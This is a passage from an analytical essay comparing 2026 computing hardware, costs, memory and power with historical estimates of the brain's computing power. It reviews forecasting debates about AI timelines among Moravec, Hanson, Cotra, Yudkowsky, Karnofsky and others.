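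*21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10^9 = 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s*

Few people can afford an Nvidia RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* gives the card's list price as $1,999 and describes a complete Dell computer containing it for about $7,500. In November 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

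The other candidate is a small desktop computer for running AI models at home. Asus, Dell and MSI started selling these in November 2026 with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, which Nvidia advertises at up to one petaflop. The Asus model starts at $4,499 (ChannelNews, *Nvidia’s RTX Spark AI Chips Arrive In Powerful New Mini PCs*), and MSI's cheapest costs about $3,000 (CGMagazine, *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Desktops Are Finally Here*, 2026).

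The RTX Spark's advertised petaflop counts 4-bit operations, including multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Measured the same way, the RTX 5090 does 3.4 petaflops. The Spark has 6,144 cores of the same generation, so at the 5090's clock speed it would do about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 32 bits, about a thirtieth of the advertised figure.

| Machine and price | Precision | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^17 for 2026 |
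|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, list price of $1,999 | 32 bits | 1.05 × 10^14 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 1/2 | 1/1,900 |
| RTX 5090, shop price of $6,599 | 32 bits | 1.05 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1/6 | 1/6,300 |
| RTX 5090, shop price of $6,599 | 4 bits, as advertised | 3.4 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 times | 1/200 |
| Asus desktop, $4,499 | 32 bits | 3 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^12 | 1/15 | 1/15,000 |
| Asus desktop, $4,499 | 4 bits, as advertised | 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2 times | 1/450 |

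American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's 1,000 dollars is about 2,000 dollars now. Adjusting for inflation doubles every figure in the fourth column. On that basis, the RTX 5090 at its list price met Moravec's target in January 2025, in the middle of the decade he named, though that price doesn't include the rest of the computer. At November 2026 prices, it reaches about a third of the target.

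Moravec's forecast was much closer than Kurzweil's. His figure falls within the range of real machines at different precisions, while Kurzweil's is too high at every precision. The 4-bit rating is fairer to Kurzweil, because he assumed special circuits that do only the simple operations of a neural network. On that rating, the best machine in the table delivers about 10^15 FLOP/s per 1,000 dollars after the correction for inflation, a level his curve reached in 2019. At 32 bits, it delivers about as much as the curve did in 2015. Computers are therefore seven to twelve years behind his forecast. They also fall short of his threshold of 10^16, which he expected them to reach in 2023, by a factor of at least ten.

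Whether Moravec's forecast succeeded or narrowly missed depends on how many bits of precision a brain-like program needs, though precision matters less for the gap with Kurzweil's forecast. Carlsmith guesses 8 bits, which favours success for Moravec. At 8 bits, without counting skipped zeros, the RTX 5090 does 8.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.3 × 10^14 per 1,000 dollars even at the shop price.

### How fast prices fell, and why they fell more slowly

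The forecasters of the 1990s saw computing power per dollar doubling every 12 months. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that the price of a FLOP/s had fallen tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years, so FLOP/s per dollar had doubled about every 14 months. Epoch AI found in 2022 that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 30 months among 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021.

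The two estimates are consistent if the slowdown began in the mid-2000s. AI Impacts' pace gives about 21 doublings in 25 years. If fewer than four of them happened after 2006, the other 17 happened in the previous 16 years, or one every 11 months. That is almost the pace Moravec reported in 1998, so he measured the trend correctly, but it ended within a decade.

Top graphics cards show the same slowdown. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for Nvidia's Titan X, which sold for $999 in 2015. Ten years later, the RTX 5090 offered 8.4 times as many FLOP/s per dollar at its list price, a doubling every 3.2 years, or every 2.8 years after adjusting for inflation. At a price of $6,599 in November 2026, the RTX 5090 offered only 2.6 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the Titan X had.

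Much of the change has a physical cause. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so each generation of chips ran faster without getting hotter. Then transistors became so small that electrons leaked through them even when they were off. Voltages stopped falling in step with size, and clock speeds stopped climbing because faster chips would have overheated. The wave-based switches that Moravec had counted on never replaced conventional transistors in commercial processors.

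Designers found speed elsewhere, by making chips do more things at once. The specifications that TOP500 gives for Blue Gene/L and TOP500 (2026) gives for LineShine show how much:

| | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | LineShine, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 65,536 | 13,789,440 | 210 times |
| Clock speed | 0.7 GHz | 1.55 GHz | 2.2 times |
| 64-bit operations per core per cycle | 4 | 128 | 32 times |
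| Theoretical peak (FLOP/s) | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2.7 × 10^18 | 15,000 times |

If a program's steps had to happen one after another, only the 2.2-fold increase in clock speed would make it run faster. The rest of the increase in computing power helps only programs that can split their work into millions of parts. A FLOP/s of 2026 is therefore less flexible than one of Moravec's instructions, though this may matter less for brain-like software than for most programs, because brains also work in parallel.

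*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) describes how progress that once came from general-purpose processors now depends on accelerators such as graphics cards, which do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. Sandberg estimates that special-purpose hardware saves a factor of ten to a hundred. Moravec wrote in 1998 that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. Without the saving from specialised hardware, his date for a 1,000-dollar computer would have slipped well into the 2030s.

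Computers also gained speed by using less precise numbers. The RTX 5090 does 16 times as many 4-bit operations as 32-bit ones, or 32 times as many if it can skip zeros. At the pace Epoch AI reports, a 16-fold improvement takes ten years. But chip designers can halve the precision only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, and software has to work with the rougher numbers. On the supercomputer test that mixes precisions, Frontier gained a factor of six in 2022, and LineShine, which has no accelerators, gained a factor of 3.6.

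Graphics card prices rose in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* reports that the RTX 5080, a smaller card that launched at $999, averaged about $1,500 in August and later passed $2,000. It attributes the rise to memory makers and Nvidia turning towards AI data centres. In his 1976 essay, Moravec expected a new mass market for chips to make them cheap quickly, but so far the AI market has raised prices for people buying a single card. The increase may not last. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) found that the RTX 5090's German price had fallen to €7,176 on 30 November, from peaks above €8,000.

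The slower fall in prices also explains why total computing power can double every nine months while a home computer hardly improves. If computing power per dollar grows by about 30% a year, as Epoch AI's series implies, buyers must nearly double their spending each year to buy 2.5 times as much computing power. Kurzweil's model included growing budgets, but he expected them to make computers cheaper at an accelerating rate.

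### What one brain-equivalent costs in 2026

The next table shows each machine's price divided by its speed. The smallest sums are only shares of a machine's price, since a buyer can't get a tenth of a card.

| If the brain needs | RTX 5090 at 32 bits | RTX 5090 at 8 bits | Asus desktop at 4 bits, as advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | $6,300 | $790 | $450 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $63,000 | $7,900 | $4,500 |
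| 10^16 FLOP/s | $630,000 | $79,000 | $45,000 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $6.3 million | $790,000 | $450,000 |

Larger machines are no cheaper per operation. A workstation with Nvidia's most advanced desktop chip offers 20 petaflops at 4 bits for $92,887, or about $4,600 per petaflop, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100*.

In the 8-bit column, 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough, costs $7,900. That is well above Moravec's $1,000, but his real test was whether a machine would cost less than a person. Spread over five years of continuous use, $7,900 is 18 cents an hour, and even 10^17 FLOP/s comes to $18 an hour. By that test, the arithmetic is already cheap enough across nearly all of Carlsmith's range, provided that 8 bits are enough and the software exists.

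These costs apply only if the chip always runs at its peak speed. Real programs rarely reach that speed, because the processor has to wait for data. The costs also leave out everything else a brain-like program would need.

### Memory

Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse comes to 100 terabytes for the whole brain. Memory is now much further from his target than speed. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so storing 100 terabytes would take about 3,100 cards and cost 20 million dollars.

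Memory is cheaper to buy without so many processors. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* gives prices for two small AI computers sold with either 64 or 128 gigabytes. The extra 64 gigabytes cost about $2,000 on Nvidia's machine and $1,300 on a competitor with an AMD chip, or $31 and $20 per gigabyte. At those rates, 100 terabytes would cost 2 to 3 million dollars. A large buyer would pay less, because these are retail prices from a year of shortage and include the makers' margins. But even at a tenth of the price, the memory would cost far more than the $7,900 for arithmetic.

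Moravec expected memory and speed to keep growing together, because buyers had generally kept computers near one megabyte per MIPS. A computer with that ratio takes about one second to run through its memory once. The RTX 5090 has one megabyte for every 3,000 MIPS. Its buyers prefer speed because they run games and neural networks, which use the same data many times.

A byte per synapse may be more than a machine needs. Carlsmith cites studies that estimate a synapse holds five bits or less, and software that only matches the brain's abilities doesn't have to store what the brain stores. Some of the data can also be stored on slower, cheaper devices. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that enough disk storage for a brain cost $300 to $3,000, and HotHardware describes a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba that reads a dictionary of 51 billion parameters straight from storage. But an emulation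 of the brain would need 15 to 30 times as much memory as Moravec allowed, if Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for the mouse are scaled up.

### Communication

A processor must also fetch the data it works on. The RTX 5090 can do enough arithmetic to match Moravec's estimate for the brain, but it can read at most 1.8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. If each of 10^14 synapses received one spike per second and each spike required reading one byte, the program would have to read 10^14 bytes per second, 56 times what one card can read. At Carlsmith's lower rate of one spike every ten seconds, it would still need about six cards.

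AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on communication alone. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The benchmark gives a computer a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, and times how fast it can explore the network by following them. The project's researchers treated each synapse as an edge and each spike arriving there as one traversal:

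*1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS*

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) are equivalent to spikes through synapses per second in the brain. In 2014 the best computer by this measure, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of the brain's estimated range. Sequoia was therefore somewhere between as fast as the brain and about thirty times slower.

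The estimate avoids having to decide how many FLOPs equal one spike, but the comparison is loose. Benchmark networks have about 32 links per point, while a neuron has several thousand. The benchmark's links are random, which makes them hard to follow, whereas many of the brain's connections are local. The count ignores signals within neurons, so it could be too low for a program that has to model dendrites.

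AI Impacts estimated that in 2015, renting enough communication to match the brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It assumed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, like the price of FLOPs, and would drop below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. At that rate, the 2026 price would be $8 to $300 an hour. If prices halved only every 2.5 years, as Epoch AI's series for graphics processors suggests, the 2026 price would be $220 to $8,000. The researchers called the growth rate of TEPS highly uncertain, and it affects the 2026 price almost as much as the firing rate does. At the slower rate, communication would cost much more than a human worker, while the arithmetic would cost a few cents an hour.

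### Power

Blue Gene/L drew 716 kilowatts when it became the first machine to pass Moravec's estimate, as much as 36,000 brains at 20 watts each. Roadrunner was more than twice as efficient, at 437 million FLOP/s per watt, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. El Capitan, now the fastest American machine, reaches 61 billion FLOP/s per watt. Efficiency rose about 320-fold in the two decades from Blue Gene/L to El Capitan, doubling every 2.3 years. Sandberg cites a 2011 study that found energy per operation halving every 1.57 years, so this trend has slowed too.

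The result again depends on precision. The workstation that reaches 20 petaflops at 4 bits has a 1,600-watt power supply, so it can do at least 1.25 × 10^13 operations per second per watt, about 200 times as many as El Capitan does at 64 bits.

| If the brain needs | Power at El Capitan's efficiency (64 bits) | Power at the workstation's efficiency (4 bits, as advertised) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.6 kilowatts | 8 watts |
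| 10^15 FLOP/s | 16 kilowatts | 80 watts |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 160 kilowatts | 800 watts |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.6 megawatts | 8 kilowatts |

If 4-bit arithmetic is good enough, a chip can now match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed while using less power than the brain. Matching a higher estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s takes four times the brain's power, which costs about a cent an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Moving data takes additional energy that a FLOP/s rating may not reflect, especially if a program has to fetch a new number from memory for every operation.

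These figures are far below some earlier warnings. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the processing and storage capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of the power humanity consumes, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take 120 years of progress. Sandberg calculated that Krauss's power estimate assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain, at the average efficiency of computers then in use. At El Capitan's efficiency, that speed would take about 6.6 gigawatts, and Carlsmith's highest figure, 10^17 operations per second, would take 1.6 megawatts.

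Data centres still use far more power than brains with the same computing power would. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 2.1 million H100-equivalents at the two largest AI sites would need about 1.5 gigawatts for the chips alone, as much as 74 million brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, their computing power equals that of about 2 million brains. Newer chips are more efficient than the H100, but the figure of brain-level arithmetic at 20 watts is for one recent chip at its lowest precision, and most installed hardware is much less efficient.

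Sandberg doubts that the brain's energy use is a good guide to what AI needs. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, because people handle each item through slow, highly redundant mental steps. A machine could use far less energy than a brain if it worked directly on a compact representation of a problem, or far more if it imitated neurons in detail.

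## Whether enough computing power produces intelligence

Cheap hardware now comes close to the speed Moravec thought was needed, so his forecast of human-level machines depends on the third step in the argument, that the software follows. He expected this because, he wrote in 1998, AI improves "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". If he was right, a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and machines as fast as the brain should soon have the brain's abilities.

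### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI had disappointed for decades, even as computers became faster, because AI researchers did not get the faster computers until the 1990s. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI programs went on running at about 1 MIPS. A computer of that speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, 100,000 dollars in the early 1980s, 10,000 by the middle of that decade, and 1,000 in 1990. After that, computers could not get much cheaper, and the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

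Moravec also matched programs' abilities to computer speeds. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS the same search would have taken nearly five years.

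Chess is his best case because chess programmers always had fast machines, which IBM, Cray and other companies lent them for the publicity. Their programs improved from beginner level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. The rest of AI lacked such hardware and advanced much less over the same forty years.

### Speed or knowledge

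Hanson thought Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they believed slow computers held those fields back. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. The fact that progress in chess followed improvements in hardware was therefore no evidence that progress in, say, common-sense reasoning would too.

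Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether programs would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, but he held that computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

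Hanson also asked why, on this theory, the field should not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered partly from experience. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, and the workstation on his desk did 20. The rest of his answer was the small model that trades researchers for faster machines. Multiplying researchers by years shows how much work each group could do before its computers were fast enough:

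| Researchers | Year in which their computers are fast enough | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 14 | 140 |

The ten would have less than a hundredth of the labour. Moravec doubted that this was enough, and so accepted that progress needed something besides speed. Hanson wanted an economist's production function, an equation that gives the rate of successful experiments for any combination of computing power and researchers. Neither had the data to write one.

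Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational neuroscientist in Poland, argued that speed was "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of the program another. He pointed to Japan's "fifth generation" project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and little had come of it. Structure was fairly simple in chess, he wrote, harder in the board game Go, and harder still in everyday thinking. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than ours, while by his estimate AI programs had run on computers up to a hundred million times too slow.

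Events in the following decade favoured Duch. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, describes a contest that Netflix launched in 2006, offering a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings. The leading entry of 2007 averaged the output of 107 separate models. Its designers had spare computing power but no good way to use it on one larger model, because wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones did not learn at all. Yudkowsky writes that this changed as deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to spread around that time. Researchers now had a method whose results kept improving as they added computation.

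Deep learning also weakened Hanson's distinction between speed and knowledge. A large network learns facts, grammar and some common sense from text during training, and it generally learns more in a bigger training run. Computing power became a way to acquire knowledge, but only after people had found the right method.

### Running a system and training one

A modern AI system uses computing power in two stages. Developers first train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over a very large set of examples, and users then run the finished system. Running compute is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, and training compute as a total, in FLOP. Estimates of the brain's computing power give the rate, and forecasters who used them to predict when human-level AI would arrive left out the compute needed for training.

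Moravec came closer than most to accounting for training. He expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results. For a robot with his figure of 10^14 operations per second, the factory computer would run at 10^17 and do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. But he did not include training when he predicted his dates. Yudkowsky points out that Moravec had no reason to in 1988, when a chess programmer wrote the code, adjusted a few values, and ran it.

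The brain has a rough equivalent of training compute, which is everything it does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure the sum is:

*10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP*

His full range for the brain gives 10^22 to 10^26. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. For later models, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates, since OpenAI does not publish the figures.

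| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10^23 | 1/10 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | More than 10^26 | More than 100 |
| GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
| Largest models of late 2026, if the trend held | | About 10^27 | 1,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation. Alexander cites Epoch AI's finding that the computing power behind leading models grows 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, the 10^26 FLOP of early 2025 becomes 10^27 by the end of 2026. The two largest AI sites, with 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s between them, could already do that much arithmetic in six days at full speed.

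Training runs therefore passed the central lifetime figure somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was trained with twenty lifetimes of computing power and still could not do most people's jobs, so one lifetime was not enough with the methods of 2023. One likely reason, noted by a commenter on the dispute described below, is that evolution has already highly optimised the brain a person is born with, whereas a network starts from random numbers. The comparison also leaves out data. The same commenter argued that text happened to be plentiful, but that for other abilities there might be too few suitable examples to learn from, however much computing power a company can buy.

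### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the brain comparison into a forecast that did include training. She wanted the date of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her calculation had four parts:

1. Estimate how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020.
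2. Reduce that amount every year, because better algorithms do the same job with less computation.
3. Estimate how fast computation gets cheaper.
4. Estimate how much a company would spend on one training run.

The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount. Cotra estimated the requirement using several comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". One was the computation in a human lifetime. Others assumed a neural network about the size of the brain and estimated the computation needed to train it on tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Longer tasks need more computation because each example takes longer to work through. The largest anchor was the computation done by all the animals in evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she gave a 10% probability to every anchor being far too low.

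The anchors are very far apart. According to Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra describes a network that uses 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^13 training updates. If each update takes one second of the network's running time, training takes 10^29 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime.

Cotra also had to judge how well human engineers do compared with nature. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 follow-up by Alexander, quotes her estimate that artificial systems were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one order of magnitude. That would raise the lifetime figure from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^26, a level the largest training runs have probably reached only since 2025.

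Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that her model had given a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She had announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, which described the numbers as "very much in flux".

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that no estimate based on the brain, however careful, can predict when human-level AI will arrive. The date depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Graphs show the growth of hardware fairly well, but nobody can plot the other two. As knowledge grows, the hardware required falls, and AI arrives when the available hardware meets that requirement, so the date can't be predicted from hardware growth alone.

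His example was Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second and strong AI would appear. Blue Gene/L already ran at fourteen times that speed in 2005, but strong AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky made the same point with energy. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that predicting AI from the brain's computing power seems reasonable only because we know less about how minds compute.

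He also tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation required for a given result every two or three years. If that had held in the past, the methods of 2006 should reproduce any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He did not believe this, because in 2006 researchers could not train deep networks at all. A steady rate describes improvements to a working method but not the method's discovery, and Cotra's report treated such breakthroughs as a separate kind of progress.

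In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that he can't both call the biological estimate irrelevant and know that its date is too late. Yudkowsky grants the point. He replies that the estimate is very little evidence about when AI will arrive, and that he expects AI before 2050 because of his own model of the field, which doesn't rely on biology.

### The replies

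Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) as a soft upper limit on when powerful AI will arrive. He agreed that researchers might find a cheaper way to build it. But he argued that if training a very large network would work, powerful AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to train one, and earlier if a better method turns up. He had made the same case in an essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

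The limit holds only if the brute-force method works, and the real disagreement between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky was over whether it does. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at roughly the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender. The models of 2026 are far beyond GPT-4 and still use large neural networks, which supports Karnofsky's view. But companies have also added new kinds of training since then, so scaling has not been tested on its own.

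Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had improved steadily with its power consumption, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's wattage, and had begun to see and to recognise speech as it approached the brain's. He thought something similar was true of computation. This is a good answer to the claim that comparing computers with brains by computing power is arbitrary, but it leaves a wide margin of error, because a rough match for insects is compatible with a large mismatch for humans.

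Karnofsky also defended Moravec. In 1988 most people thought that human-level AI was nowhere near. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, and by that standard Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky with a version of Hanson's production function, in which progress comes from computing power, research labour and time. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, so computing power probably explains more of the progress. Faster machines also let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. This is the most defensible form of Moravec's premise, because it emphasises the growth in computing power without claiming that intelligence appears at any particular computing speed.

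### How the 2020 forecast has fared

By 2026 Cotra's median of 2050 looked too late to most people who follow the question. In 2022 she had already moved it to 2040, and Alexander says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He found the error by comparing her inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Her main source measured how much less computation it took in 2019 than in 2012 to reach a fixed score in image recognition. Researchers later found that such efficiency gains are much slower on easy tasks, where people have already made the simple improvements, than on the hardest ones.

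Multiplying computing power by efficiency gives "effective compute". Cotra's inputs implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 230, so effective compute grew as much in five years as she had expected it to grow in more than nine.

These measurements also show that Moravec's premise, that AI progress would depend on cheaper machines, needs revising. In Epoch AI's data on graphics processors, computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, used because the factors multiply, that is only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute. Better algorithms account for a little under half, and the remaining two-fifths or so came from companies spending more and training for longer.

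Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound and one input was wrong. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median forecast of 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version in 2025 and got 2030. Alexander adds that removing all the biological anchors except a brain-sized network with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the date, because the calculation spans about twelve orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude every year.

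*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this verdict and sides with Yudkowsky. Its main argument is that multiplying several rough guesses gives a useful estimate only when every guess is roughly right. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. But one guess with no connection to reality ruins the product, and averaging it with others does not repair it. The essay's example is the evolutionary anchor, where over 90% of the computation comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a human mind.

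The essay also disputes Alexander's claim that no change of method has disrupted the trend. From about 2024, companies had models work through long chains of reasoning before answering, an approach called test-time compute. GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter on the essay thought the new method had produced about two years of progress almost for free, but doubted that this could continue because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

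David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a flaw that earlier critics had missed. Cotra estimated how far machines lag behind the brain from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no information about the state of machine learning in 2020. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's complaint, because the estimate leaves out the level of knowledge at a particular date.

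Forecasters have since stopped using the brain to estimate how much computing power is needed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It estimates the computing power this requires from the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Forecasters can update this kind of estimate with each year's results, unlike one based on a count of synapses, but they have to assume that success on the measured tasks carries over to real work.

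### A sceptical estimate from 2023

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a much lower probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023), an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy held to challenge its own views. They defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human worker. They listed the events that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

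| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemic and depression cause no long delay | 38% |

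The last row combines five separate estimates. The product of all the rows is 0.4%.

The method states its assumptions clearly and correctly separates an impressive AI system from one that can replace most labour. But multiplying many moderate probabilities always gives a small result, and forecasters will set the later probabilities too low if they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, algorithms good enough to do most jobs would attract money for chips and help engineers design robots.

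Developments since 2023 mainly affect the first three rows. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the cost of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. Treating those three steps as certain and leaving the rest of the table unchanged would raise the result from 0.4% to about 10%. The remaining doubt would be about robots, factories and politics, which estimates of the brain's computing power do not address.

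### What it takes to run a current model

The brain estimates are on firmer ground as a guide to running compute. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Producing one token takes about two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter that the model uses at that moment. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* includes a rough guess, which Anthropic's Claude inferred from GPT-5's price and speed, that GPT-5 uses about 100 billion parameters at a time, out of one or two trillion in total. At 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone speaks, the arithmetic is:

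*2 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s*

This speed is a fifth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure. Even if the guess about GPT-5's size is ten times too low, the speed is still below 10^15 FLOP per second. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up one or two terabytes, about a hundredth of the memory Moravec attributed to the brain. Training it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as much computation as running it at this speed for about 80,000 years.

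For reading, reasoning and writing, these figures support Carlsmith's judgment that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, but they do not cover the physical skills that occupy much of the brain. They also explain why brain-level hardware arrived without human-level AI. A 2005 computer with enough memory could have run a model of this size at a usable speed, but nobody could have produced the model then.

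The cost of running AI has since fallen much faster than hardware prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of ten comes from changes such as smaller models that match the performance of larger ones, more efficient ways of running models, and possibly lower profit margins.

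Some of this saving shifts computation from running to training, because a developer who spends more on training can get the same answers from a smaller model. The figure also describes the price of a fixed level of ability, and the newest models can still be expensive, especially when they reason at length. But a tenfold yearly gain from sources other than hardware means that the computing power required for a given mental task depends on what engineers know, as Yudkowsky argued, and can't be determined by studying the brain alone. For tasks that AI can already do, this requirement has been falling faster than Moravec expected computers to improve.

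## Moravec's timetable for robots and what robots can do now

Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to clean, cook and carry things in addition to thinking. Software that reads and writes with less computing power than he estimated the brain has therefore confirms only part of his forecast. The rest depends on whether robots have gained physical skills as fast as he predicted.

### Four generations of robots

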